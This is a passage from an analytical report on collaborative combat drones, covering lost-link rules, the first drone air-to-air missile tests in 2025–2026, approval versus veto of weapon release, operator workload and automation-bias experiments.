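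In all three F-22 trials, the pilot commanded a single drone. The Navy used two drones, but their leader was not flying a real aircraft. None of these trials tested a pilot leading several drones against real opponents, which would be much harder.

### Lost link and changes of controller

When a conventional uncrewed aircraft loses contact, it might follow pre-set instructions to climb, fly to a chosen point and then return home. Air traffic controllers and other pilots know these instructions in advance and can plan around them. The test pilot in War on the Rocks contrasts this with CCA software, which may find its own solutions, but does not describe what a CCA does when it loses contact. The public accounts of the trials above do not explain this either. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists operation without contact and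 operation under electronic interference among the things the Air Force still has to test.

Designers can program an aircraft that loses contact with its pilot to return to base, circle in a safe area until contact resumes, or continue its last task. Returning is the most predictable, but an enemy could then send the whole force home by jamming its radios. Continuing the task keeps the aircraft useful, but the aircraft may act on an order that the pilot has since tried to cancel. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second will travel 15 kilometres if it waits one minute before reacting to a lost link.

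The F-22's radio silence makes it harder to decide what a drone should do when it loses contact. If the pilot deliberately transmits nothing for ten minutes, the drone should carry on, but if jamming causes the silence, withdrawing might be safer. The software could distinguish the two cases if the pilot announced the silence beforehand, or if the drone could still receive another friendly signal.

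Weapons need separate rules. Designers must decide what happens if the link fails after the pilot has approved a shot but before the missile launches. They could let the approval expire after a few seconds, or cancel it whenever contact drops.

Several people could take over control when the link works. The test pilot expects operators to command CCAs from fighters, tanker aircraft or the ground. The F-22 is due to be the first fighter used for this, and the Air Force intends to add the F-35. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that the US services also want to pass control of their drones to one another. A Navy pilot could then direct a nearby Air Force drone.

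Reaper crews already make a simpler handover of control after take-off and before landing. With more possible controllers, the system needs a clear rule about whose orders take priority. Otherwise, an F-22 pilot might send a drone east to meet a threat while a ground operator orders it home. The accounts of the trials do not specify who would have priority.

Taking over a CCA also gives a person less direct control than taking over a Reaper, because the new controller sends a different order and the software still flies the aircraft. The test pilot's command to fly a set heading is closer to direct control, but the aircraft still makes the turn itself.

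### Other combat drones

Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat for the Australian air force. In June 2025 an operator aboard an Australian E-7A, a large radar aircraft, directed two real MQ-28s and a simulated third against an airborne target. The operator controlled more real drones than the F-22 pilots did in the American trials, but worked at a console while somebody else flew the E-7A. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a fighter pilot could manage alone.

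The MQ-28 also flew in Valiant Shield, a large American exercise in the Pacific, from 22 June to 1 July 2026. It flew with F-35 and F-15EX fighters and several kinds of support aircraft, according to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* (2026). Steve Parker, who heads Boeing's defence business, called the MQ-28 "combat capable". Before the exercise, the US military said that the MQ-28 would fly offensive and defensive missions against aircraft, and that a human would stay in the loop "for all critical decisions", according to DVIDS's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (2026). AVweb's report doesn't describe the orders the MQ-28 received or how well it carried them out, so the exercise is better evidence that the aircraft can fly with a large force than that it is useful in combat.

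Turkey's Kizilelma, a jet built by Baykar, first flew in December 2022 and has since fired an air-to-air missile at a target drone. In December 2025, Baykar announced that two Kizilelmas had flown in close formation without human steering. The formation flight is useful evidence of flight autonomy, but it does not show whether a fighter pilot can direct the aircraft with broad orders.

European companies have so far demonstrated more software than aircraft. Helsing's Centaur software flew a Gripen E in 2025 with a pilot on board, but the company's own combat drone, the CA-1 Europa, was only a full-size model when it was presented that September, with a first flight planned for 2027. To save time, Airbus chose an American drone, the Kratos Valkyrie, to carry its own mission software.

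China displayed several uncrewed combat jets at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Two months later, its air force released video of a GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing drone, flying in formation with crewed fighters. According to TWZ, China has many programmes for such aircraft. Neither the parade nor the video showed who gives the drones orders or how their software handles those orders.

Shield AI is developing its own aircraft, the X-BAT, alongside its software for the YFQ-44A. In October 2025, the company presented the X-BAT as a jet fighter that takes off and lands vertically, without a runway, and claimed a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles. It planned to start vertical take-off tests in 2026. Hivemind's flights on other aircraft support the company's claims about the software, but they did not test the airframe and engine that the X-BAT's range and vertical landing depend on.

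### Production and the first large exercise

The US Air Force decided to buy CCAs before it had finished working out how to command them. Anduril and General Atomics both received production contracts in June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). As late as April, the Air Force had not decided whether to buy one type or both. Centrum.cz reports that the orders included mission software and came months earlier than planned because both aircraft had met the requirements. The production versions, named FQ-42 Vengeance and FQ-44 Fury, drop the "Y" that marks a prototype.

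The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and 1,000 in the long run. An earlier goal was just over 150 by the end of the decade. If deliveries begin in 2027 and spread evenly over six years, reaching the first target would take:

- 500 aircraft ÷ 6 years = about 83 aircraft a year

Airforce Technology reports that the Air Force's 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to buy CCAs and $150 million towards purchases in 2028. The 500 may include later designs as well as the two current ones. Stassis reports that an FQ-42A reached Creech in September 2026 to continue testing.

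Helfrich defends the early start, arguing that an "85% solution" crews can use today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. Operators can find problems while designers can still fix them, and the common software standard should make some fixes cheaper. But the Air Force risks buying many aircraft before it knows whether pilots can control them in a crowded battle, and a problem with the radios or cockpit controls would affect every aircraft.

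Emerald Flag, a test exercise in Florida, was the first opportunity to try this on a larger scale. Trevithick and Altman reported on 3 December 2026 that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had left Creech for Tyndall Air Force Base, about 1,785 miles away. Neither type can refuel in flight, so the journey gave some idea of their range. The Air Force had not published any results from the exercise by that date.

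Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, had explained the plan in September. The drones would join older and newer crewed fighters in a simulated offensive against enemy aircraft, and the unit would try the whole chain of CCA steps live for the first time. He expected the drones to play a small part. He wanted to answer basic questions, such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?"

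## The first air-to-air missile launches, November 2025 to November 2026

Both American types at Emerald Flag had already fired an air-to-air missile in 2026, and a Turkish and an Australian type had done so in late 2025. All four are jets designed to fly on their own software, unlike the Reaper, whose crews hit target drones with missiles in 2017 and 2020. In the best-documented test, the person who authorised the shot sat in a different aircraft and did not steer the one that fired.

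### Kizilelma, 28 November 2025

Baykar's Kizilelma made the first of these launches. According to FlightGlobal, it shot down an aerial target on 28 November 2025 with a Gökdoğan, a Turkish missile for combat beyond visual range. The Aviationist's *Boeing's MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) notes that the target was a real drone and that the video of the test shows the missile hitting it.

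Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, dates the test to December and writes that the Kizilelma launched two missiles, one at a physical target. The date is probably a mistake, because TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reproduces a 30 November industry post about the test. The other missile may have come from a separate launch.

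The test is good evidence that a jet-powered combat drone can launch a radar-guided missile and hit an aircraft in flight. Neither FlightGlobal nor TWZ identifies who found the target or who gave permission to fire, so the test is poor evidence of how people and software divided the work.

### MQ-28 Ghost Bat, 8 December 2025

Ten days later, Boeing and the Australian air force fired an AIM-120 from an MQ-28 over the Woomera range in South Australia. The MQ-28 worked with an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A radar aircraft, and all three took off from different places. Boeing (2025) describes the engagement in this order:

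1. An operator aboard the E-7A took "custodianship" of the MQ-28, with responsibility for its safety and for overseeing the engagement.
2. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28 and provided the sensor coverage.
3. The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and the three aircraft shared the data.
4. The MQ-28 adjusted its position.
5. The E-7A gave authorisation to engage.
6. The MQ-28 launched the missile, which destroyed the target, a Phoenix jet drone.

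Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, chief of the Australian air force, described the same chain the next day. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), he said the target was passed to the E-7A, whose operator "provided the command authorities" for the MQ-28 to engage and fire.

A Reaper crew identifies the target and fires from the same ground station. At Woomera, the Super Hornet identified the target, the E-7A operator had the authority to fire, and the MQ-28 carried the missile. The E-7A operator was in the loop for weapon release and on the loop for the MQ-28's manoeuvre. It is unclear how much the Super Hornet's crew relied on their aircraft's electronics to identify the target.

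Splitting the work this way can make a wrong shot more or less likely. The E-7A has its own long-range radar, so its operator could have checked the target independently. If the operator looked only at the shared track, an error by the Super Hornet would have reached all three aircraft. Something similar happened in 2003, when Patriot batteries reinforced each other's false detection of a missile. This made no difference on the range, because everyone knew which aircraft was the target.

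It is also unclear how much the MQ-28 could have done alone. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing said before the test that another aircraft would point the MQ-28 towards the target, and that the MQ-28 would then find, track and target it autonomously. Boeing did not repeat that claim in its account of the shot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* notes that neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the aircraft could identify and track the target by itself. TWZ found no infrared search sensor in photographs of the trial, though some other MQ-28s have one. The aircraft had a prominent nose cone of the kind that protects a radar, but it may not have contained a working one.

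*Boeing Australia's MQ-28 Test Raises Key Autonomy Questions*, published by the Turkish defence site TurDef, argues that an aircraft relying on outside data is not making its own judgements, and compares the MQ-28 unfavourably with the Kizilelma. It is right that the test is no evidence that the MQ-28 can find a target without help. It also warns that the E-7A, a large aircraft based on the Boeing 737, would have to fly dangerously close to the fighting to supply radar data. In this test the Super Hornet supplied the data, so the E-7A may have needed only a working link, but the Super Hornet's crew still had to be near enough to detect the target.

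TurDef also expects a mature combat drone to decide for itself whether to attack, within rules set beforehand. An aircraft that waits for human approval would not meet that standard, however good its software. The US Air Force has made waiting for approval a principle of its programme.

The released video shows the launch and people congratulating each other, but not the missile hitting the drone. The claim that the missile destroyed its target therefore rests on statements from Boeing, the minister and Chappell. The US Air Force and Navy supported the trial, so a false claim would have been hard to keep up.

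Photo captions have also caused some confusion about whether the missile was live. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) calls it a "live weapon", but some official captions reproduced by TWZ describe an MQ-28 with a NAIM-120, an inert version of the AIM-120. The ground crew probably used the inert missile to prepare for the shot, since the trial lasted almost four weeks and other captions mention an ordinary AIM-120. Even so, destroying the target does not prove that the missile had a warhead, because a direct hit can destroy a small drone without one.

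Wing Commander Phillip Parsons, who commanded the Australian detachment, said the team went from the idea of the shot to the launch in nine months. Sergeant James Howitt, one of the armourers, said they had to develop a new way of lifting the missile onto an aircraft that sits much lower than a Super Hornet. He was also used to doing checks with a pilot in the cockpit.

FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports four human commands, one of which was presumably the authorisation to engage. The figure is low partly because it leaves out much of the human work. The Super Hornet's crew also flew their aircraft and helped to supply the target data.

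### YFQ-44A, announced 15 July 2026

The US Air Force began more cautiously. In early 2026 it started captive-carry tests, flying an aircraft with an inert missile attached but not releasing it. The service's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* lists what the engineers wanted to check, including structural strength, the missile's effect on the aircraft's flight, and whether the missile and aircraft worked together.

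The next tests checked the data link between the aircraft and the missile. The aircraft also had to carry out an operator's commands precisely in a simulated environment, according to the Air Force's July announcement on DVIDS. Because these tests come before a launch, engineers can be fairly confident that a failed launch was not caused by the basic carriage of the missile or the connection to it.

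The YFQ-44A then fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert, less than nine months after its first flight. Mark Shushnar, a vice president at Anduril, described the sequence in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). After the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base, Anduril's Lattice software "ingested a target track". An operator then ordered the attack, and the aircraft launched the missile.

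Shushnar's account differs from the one in New Atlas, in which the drone located the target mostly by itself. His word "ingested" suggests that the software received a track from elsewhere. This would make sense with a digital target, which reflects no radar waves and gives off no heat for a sensor to detect. The testers could instead have fed the software simulated sensor readings and let it form the track, but Shushnar did not say that they had. His statement is the better evidence because his company built the aircraft and the software. It supports the narrower claim that the software could use a track, but the launch did not show that the drone could find an aircraft with its own sensors.

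Reporters also disagreed about whether the missile was live. Breaking Defense and New Atlas call it live. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) reports yellow and brown bands on the missile, which normally indicate an explosive warhead and a rocket motor. But an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that the missile was inert.

The term "live-fire" probably caused much of the confusion, because it can mean only that an aircraft launched a missile. This missile's motor clearly worked, so "inert" must mean that it had no explosive warhead. The yellow band is harder to explain, but it might mark a small charge of the kind test missiles can carry to destroy them if they stray. The spokesperson's direct answer is still stronger evidence than a reading of a poor-quality photograph, and the test had no airborne target for a warhead to destroy.

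General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give more details, citing operational security. If the target existed only as data, the missile's radar could not have locked on to it in the usual way, so he may have meant that the missile steered by data about the target's simulated position.

Shushnar also called the shot a "beyond-line-of-sight strike". The phrase could refer to the radio link to the operator or the distance to the target. If it refers to the link, the test supports the idea that a distant operator can order a shot without steering the aircraft, since a delay of a second or two matters little for a single command.

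### YFQ-42A, November 2026

General Atomics took longer, although its YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, before Anduril's aircraft. The Air Force grounded the YFQ-42A for about a month in spring 2026 after one crashed in the California desert. By mid-July, according to Trevithick, the aircraft had not been seen in public with a weapon.

The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November 2026. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026), published on 30 November, reports that the missile was launched from an internal weapons bay, a first for a CCA. The YFQ-44A and the MQ-28 carried their missiles externally. Carrying a missile in a bay reduces drag and makes the aircraft harder to see on radar, but launching it takes more steps because the doors have to open and the missile has to drop clear through disturbed air before its motor starts.

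Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that the team had first run the same kinds of captive-carry and data-link tests as for the YFQ-44A. The target was again digital, according to the Air Force statement reported in Vlădescu's Romanian news article, *Forțele Aeriene americane au testat o rachetă cu drona de luptă YFQ-42A* (2026). General Atomics did not describe the target, the warhead or the person who authorised the launch, so its account is mainly useful as evidence about the weapons bay.

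In the table, "not disclosed" marks details of the July shot that neither Anduril nor the Air Force made public. "Not given" marks details missing from the accounts of the other tests above.

| | Kizilelma | MQ-28 | YFQ-44A | YFQ-42A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 November 2025 | 8 December 2025 | Announced 15 July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Target | Real drone | Real drone, a Phoenix jet | Digital | Digital |
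| Missile | Gökdoğan; warhead not given | AIM-120, live according to the Australian Department of Defence | AIM-120, inert according to the US Air Force | AIM-120; warhead not given |
| Who detected and identified the target | Not given | The Super Hornet, with a crew aboard | Software received a track; its source is not disclosed | Not given |
| Who authorised release | Not given | An operator aboard the E-7A | An operator on the ground | Not given; Air Force policy requires a human |
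| Software before launch | Not given | Moved the aircraft into position | Took in the track and acted on the order to engage | Not given |
| Software after launch | Not given | Not given | Not disclosed | Not given |

### "Will not autonomously employ weapons"

The Air Force has promised that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons", while General Dale White has spoken of an autonomous firing "sequence" within "pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible as long as a person has first decided on the attack.

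A shot could work like this:

1. The operator picks one track on the display and orders an attack on it. The order includes limits, such as an area to fire from and a time by which the permission runs out.
2. Software flies the aircraft to a position from which the missile can reach the target.
3. It passes the target's position and speed to the missile.
4. It checks that the shot is still within the operator's limits.
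5. It releases the missile.

The operator makes the decision first. Software then completes White's "sequence", and White's "parameters" are the limits the operator sets. Shushnar's description of the July shot fits this reading, because the operator ordered an attack on a particular target.

The time between the order and the launch matters, however. Suppose that the permission lasts 60 seconds, and that the drone and its target approach each other at a combined 500 metres per second:

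- Change in the distance between them = 500 metres per second × 60 seconds = 30 kilometres

In that minute the target could turn for home, or a friendly fighter could fly between the two aircraft. The software would respond only if its sensors detected the change and its limits covered it. The Air Force could shorten the time the permission lasts, or require the operator to confirm just before launch. New Atlas reports that the operator gave the fire order after the software had computed the intercept, which would leave little time for such changes. Shushnar mentions only the order to engage. The two accounts may describe the same moment, or the operator may have given two orders.

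During the captive-carry tests, the Air Force had said only that "throughout development and testing, a human retains authority over weapons release decisions". Someone can retain authority over a decision while delegating it, as a commander does when giving a unit permission to fire, and the statement covered only development and testing. The July wording is firmer. It leaves the decision itself "exclusively with a human operator" and calls human oversight a "foundational principle" of the programme, but it does not specify whether the operator must approve each target separately. The engagement's classification under US policy would also depend on this.

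The July announcement adds that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". Nobody can literally guarantee this for an aircraft that depends on a radio link.

### From the test range to a battle

The American launches showed that both CCAs can carry an AIM-120 and release it safely, and the YFQ-44A fired on an operator's order. The programme needed all of these steps to succeed. The Turkish and Australian tests went further because their missiles hit a real aircraft, and the MQ-28 did this using target data from a crewed fighter.

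A single success for each aircraft is weak evidence of reliability. If each had a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in 16. Manufacturers also have more reason to publicise a successful shot than a failed one.

These tests barely involved identification. The Air Force fired over "secluded airspace" at a target the testers had created themselves, so there was no risk that it was an airliner. At Woomera, the two friendly aircraft in the air were both sharing data with the MQ-28. A harder test would mix hostile aircraft with civil ones and a friendly fighter whose identification equipment had failed, as the Tornado's had in 2003. The testers would count how often the operator and the software together picked the wrong aircraft.

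To be 95% confident that wrong identifications happen less than once in 100 decisions, testers would have to see about 300 independent decisions in a row without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ = about 0.05). No one will fire 300 missiles for such a test, but testers can present hundreds of digital targets, which are simulated aircraft, without launching anything. The results would still depend on how well the simulation reproduced the errors of real sensors.

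None of the accounts of the four launches mentions jamming. An enemy could try to block the operator's approval, the shared target data, or any updates sent to the missile in flight. The MQ-28 shot depended on more of these links than an attack by a single crewed fighter would. If jamming blocked only the approval, the aircraft would not fire. If it blocked the target data after approval, the aircraft might fire at a position the target had already left.

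Real opponents also try to avoid missiles. Suppose that a missile takes 40 seconds to arrive, and that the target is flying towards it at 300 metres per second when the drone fires:

- If the target keeps coming, it ends up 300 × 40 = 12 kilometres closer
- If it turns around at once, it ends up almost 12 kilometres further away

The missile would have to fly almost 24 kilometres further in the second case, and might run out of speed. Before firing, the drone's software therefore has to estimate how the opponent could react. An opponent with missiles might also shoot back. Boeing called the Phoenix a "fighter-class" target, but neither Boeing nor the Australian military reported that the target tried to escape, and it did not fire at the MQ-28.

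## How much control approving or vetoing a shot gives

If a drone needs an operator's approval to fire, the operator can stop any shot by withholding approval. To tell which shots to stop, the operator needs independent evidence about the target, some understanding of where the software fails, enough time, and a working link.

### What the operator needs to know

Suppose a drone's radar picks up an aircraft at 60 kilometres, and the operator's screen shows a red symbol labelled "hostile". The symbol shows the software's conclusion, so the operator cannot check that conclusion by looking only at the symbol. The operator needs independent evidence, meaning evidence that could contradict the software when it is wrong, such as a reply from the aircraft's IFF equipment, a track from another aircraft's radar or a controller's list of friendly flights.

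If the software proposes 100 attacks and 5 of them are on the wrong aircraft:

- With an independent check that catches nine errors in ten, 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 wrong attacks get through on average
- With a check that uses only the software's own data, all 5 may get through

An enemy will try to cause such errors. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a Chinese strategy of using electronic warfare to "hide the real and inject the false". If a false signal fools the drone's sensors, the false track also appears on the operator's screen, and the operator needs another source to detect it.

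The operator also has to know when to be suspicious, because nobody can check every request with equal care. Hayhurst and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum", in which users become less alert as a system becomes more automated and seems more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The operator of a drone that is almost always right may therefore be badly prepared for its rare mistakes.

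### How long a decision takes

In a hypothetical engagement, a drone and a target approach each other at a combined 600 metres per second. The software sends the operator a request for permission to fire when they are 60 kilometres apart, and the drone has to fire by the time they are 30 kilometres apart. The operator needs 10 seconds to decide, and sending the request and the answer over the link takes a total of 1.5 seconds.

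- Time available = 30,000 metres ÷ 600 metres per second = 50 seconds
- Time needed = 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 seconds
- Distance lost = 11.5 seconds × 600 metres per second = 6.9 kilometres

The answer arrives when the target is still 53.1 kilometres away, with 38.5 seconds to spare. The operator could use some of that time to compare the track with another radar or ask a controller about it. Approval is feasible here, and requiring a second source would probably be feasible too.

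Suppose four drones request permission to fire at the same moment, each at a different aircraft, and the operator handles the requests one at a time. The link delay adds to the total time only once, because the other requests arrive while the operator is busy with the first.

- Wait for the last answer = 4 × 10 + 1.5 = 41.5 seconds
- Distance lost = 41.5 seconds × 600 metres per second = 24.9 kilometres

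The fourth drone gets its answer with 8.5 seconds left. If each decision took 12.5 seconds instead of 10, or if a fifth drone joined the queue, the last answer would come too late, after 51.5 seconds. The fourth request also waits on the screen for half a minute before the operator turns to it, so the target may have changed course. In theory the operator can still approve or veto each shot, but there is almost no time to check anything twice.

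In a close fight, the two aircraft might be 3 kilometres apart and closing at 500 metres per second:

- Time until they meet = 3,000 metres ÷ 500 metres per second = 6 seconds

The operator would have to decide in less than 4.5 seconds for the answer to reach the drone before the aircraft pass each other. A pilot in a nearby fighter would have a shorter link delay but would still need 10 seconds to decide. A veto would also come too late, because an operator who takes 10 seconds to notice a mistake can't stop a shot that happens within 6 seconds.

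Designers could have a person approve the shot before the close fight begins and let software choose when to fire. That person would still select the target, but could not react to anything that changed after the approval.

### When the operator does not answer

If the operator doesn't respond or the link fails, an approval system holds fire and a veto system fires. Suppose again that the software proposes 100 shots, 5 of them wrong. The operator doesn't respond to 20 of the proposals, of which 1 is wrong, and judges the other 80 perfectly.

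| | Right shots lost | Wrong shots fired |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 19 | 0 |
| Veto | 0 | 1 |

The two systems give the same result for the 80 requests that the operator answers. They differ only in the other 20, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a lost shot would do. That harm is greatest when the drone is defending a crewed fighter.

The example probably makes the veto look more effective than it is. Operators are most likely to miss a request when several aircraft are close together and the situation is confusing, which is also when the software is more likely to be wrong. Unanswered requests could therefore have a higher error rate than answered ones.

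The rule may also change how a doubtful operator behaves. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research that found people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A wrong shot requires the operator to act under an approval rule but only to do nothing under a veto rule, so an unsure operator may let more doubtful shots go ahead with a veto. Their own experiment could not test this because it measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they failed to step in unprompted.

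A drone that fires unless its operator vetoes the shot can be programmed to hold fire when it loses contact. This solves only part of the problem, because the operator may also fail to veto a shot while looking at another screen, which software can't easily detect.

Requiring approval makes each shot depend on the communications link. An enemy can stop every shot by jamming the link and might trigger one by imitating the approval signal. Aerospace America reported that speakers at a 2026 aviation forum raised the possibility of false communications. The approval signal therefore needs strong protection against forgery.

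### How many drones one person can supervise

Researchers estimate how many vehicles one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

- Fan-out = time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes + 1

The "+ 1" is the vehicle that the person is dealing with while the others look after themselves. If a drone on patrol can be left alone for 50 seconds and each interaction takes 10 seconds:

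- Fan-out = 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6 drones

Each of these drones takes up 10 seconds of every minute, so six fill the whole minute, leaving a ground operator no pause and a fighter pilot no time to fly. A pilot who could spare half of each minute could handle three. In a fight, a drone might need attention again after only 15 seconds, and the formula then gives 2.5 drones, or two in practice.

The fan-out estimate assumes that the drones need attention one at a time, but in combat one enemy formation can trigger requests from all of them at once. The 41.5-second queue above involved only four drones, well below the limit of six. The estimate also omits the time an operator needs to recall what each drone was doing, and it counts a careless answer the same as a careful one.

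In simulator studies, the number of aircraft one person can supervise depends heavily on the job. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 uncrewed aircraft, given enough automation and good warning displays. But that operator only monitored the condition of the aircraft. The researchers treated control of missions and sensors as a separate problem that needed its own experiment, so the figure of 15 doesn't show how many shots a person could judge.

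People on the ground had a broader job in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*. They monitored the aircraft, analysed sensor data and decided where to send each aircraft. Three aircraft were relatively manageable, but more than six were harder. The researchers attributed this mainly to interactions between aircraft, which increase faster than the number of aircraft. Three aircraft form 3 pairs, while six form 15.

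Grouping the aircraft into teams helped because participants could give one order to a team and stay on the loop for its members' actions. The same method would suit a search by several CCAs, but would suit weapon release much less well, since one approval for a team's attack could cover several targets the operator had not looked at separately.

In *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*, participants flew a flight simulator across three screens while drones sent them requests on a fourth. When a beep announced a request, the participant had to search nine grey images for a person and answer yes or no, ahead of all other tasks. The mission was search and rescue, and the researchers wanted to estimate mental workload from physiological measurements. But the request has the same form as a request to fire, and in a weapons version of the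 experiment, researchers could count wrong answers as well as measure workload.

AFRL's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (2025) reports that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones while flying in an air-combat training scenario over Florida. In the F-22 trials, each pilot directed only one drone.

Aerospace America describes what appears to be the same test, in which the two fighters and two XQ-58s took part in a two-against-two scenario beyond visual range, and says the test unit operates only two XQ-58s. If the accounts describe one test, the pilots must have shared the pair or passed it between them. The main aim was to study the pilots' workload and awareness, and the team recommended ways for a cockpit display to show a drone's current and planned actions. Eglin Air Force Base's *Valkyrie test missions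 advance AF human-machine teaming* calls the test a demanding, operator-driven evaluation, but none of the three accounts gives a figure for workload or mistakes.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, said in February 2026 that the mental burden of managing other aircraft was "quite high", according to the Air & Space Forces Association's transcript. He expects it to fall as the software improves. Colonel Timothy Helfrich said this had already begun in simulators, where pilots at first wanted every piece of information and control over every small action. After watching the software do a task hundreds of times, they asked to see less and gave it broader orders.

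Shorter interactions let a pilot handle more drones, as the fan-out formula predicts. However, removing information from the display also leaves the pilot with less evidence for catching a mistake. A pilot may need to see much more to approve a shot than to direct a patrol.

Jensen also expects dozens of people to deal with a single drone in a day. A busy pilot could then pass a request to someone with more time, but that person would first have to learn what the drone had been doing, which would use up part of the time saved.

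### Do people accept the software's advice?

Even an operator with enough time may simply agree with the software. In the largest experiment on this in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's.

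Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. They had 7 or 10 seconds to look at each aircraft, and some of its features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

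Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so if nearly all the changes came after a disagreement, participants switched in about 46% of disagreements. In rounds with AI advice, those who had got every practice round wrong switched over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every one right.

The estimated chance of people switching their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. The differences are modest, though, and the switching rate alone doesn't distinguish automation bias from sensible use of good advice.

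Kahn and colleagues made that separation in a follow-up with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to check the AI's advice.

The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. Both figures are shares of all the rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, according to a statistical model that allowed for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets accepted some wrong advice even though they had a picture they could check.

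The two groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds, which would be a serious case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine that is right. This figure probably overstates the distrust. The cadets made 2,360 identifications, 44% of them with AI advice and half of those at the easier level:

- Easier rounds with AI advice = 2,360 × 0.44 ÷ 2 = about 519

The comparison contains 516 rounds, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

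People deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then made the final choice about whether to fire a missile.

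When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, even though the robot had told them that it could make mistakes. They were right in 72.1% of trials before hearing from it, but in only 53.8% after it disagreed, which is close to guessing. Holbrook and colleagues intended the task to make people feel that lives depended on an uncertain decision, not to resemble real military identification.

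*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by contrast, found no automation bias among military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used to choose targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

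This is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, although Shereshevsky stresses that it is one study with clear limitations. It measured which source people preferred, and someone who is more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague may still fail to notice when the machine is wrong. People's accounts of their own reasoning also don't show whether they would notice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, no participant mentioned blindly following the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But Holbrook's participants often gave way to a machine in practice.

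The results of these experiments may differ largely because only some participants could check the advice. The cadets had the aircraft's picture and a guide to its features, and they seldom accepted a wrong answer. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. Those who deferred to the robot had averaged 49% confidence in their first answer, compared with 66% among those who kept theirs. Horowitz and Kahn similarly found that people who did badly during practice were the most likely to change their minds.

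An operator approving a shot beyond visual range usually cannot see the target and may have only the track that the software has already classified. The operator's position is therefore closer to that of Holbrook's participants than to that of the cadets. This is a reason to expect automation bias in such decisions unless the operator has another source of information, but no published experiment with CCA pilots has yet settled the question.

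### Choices made before the request

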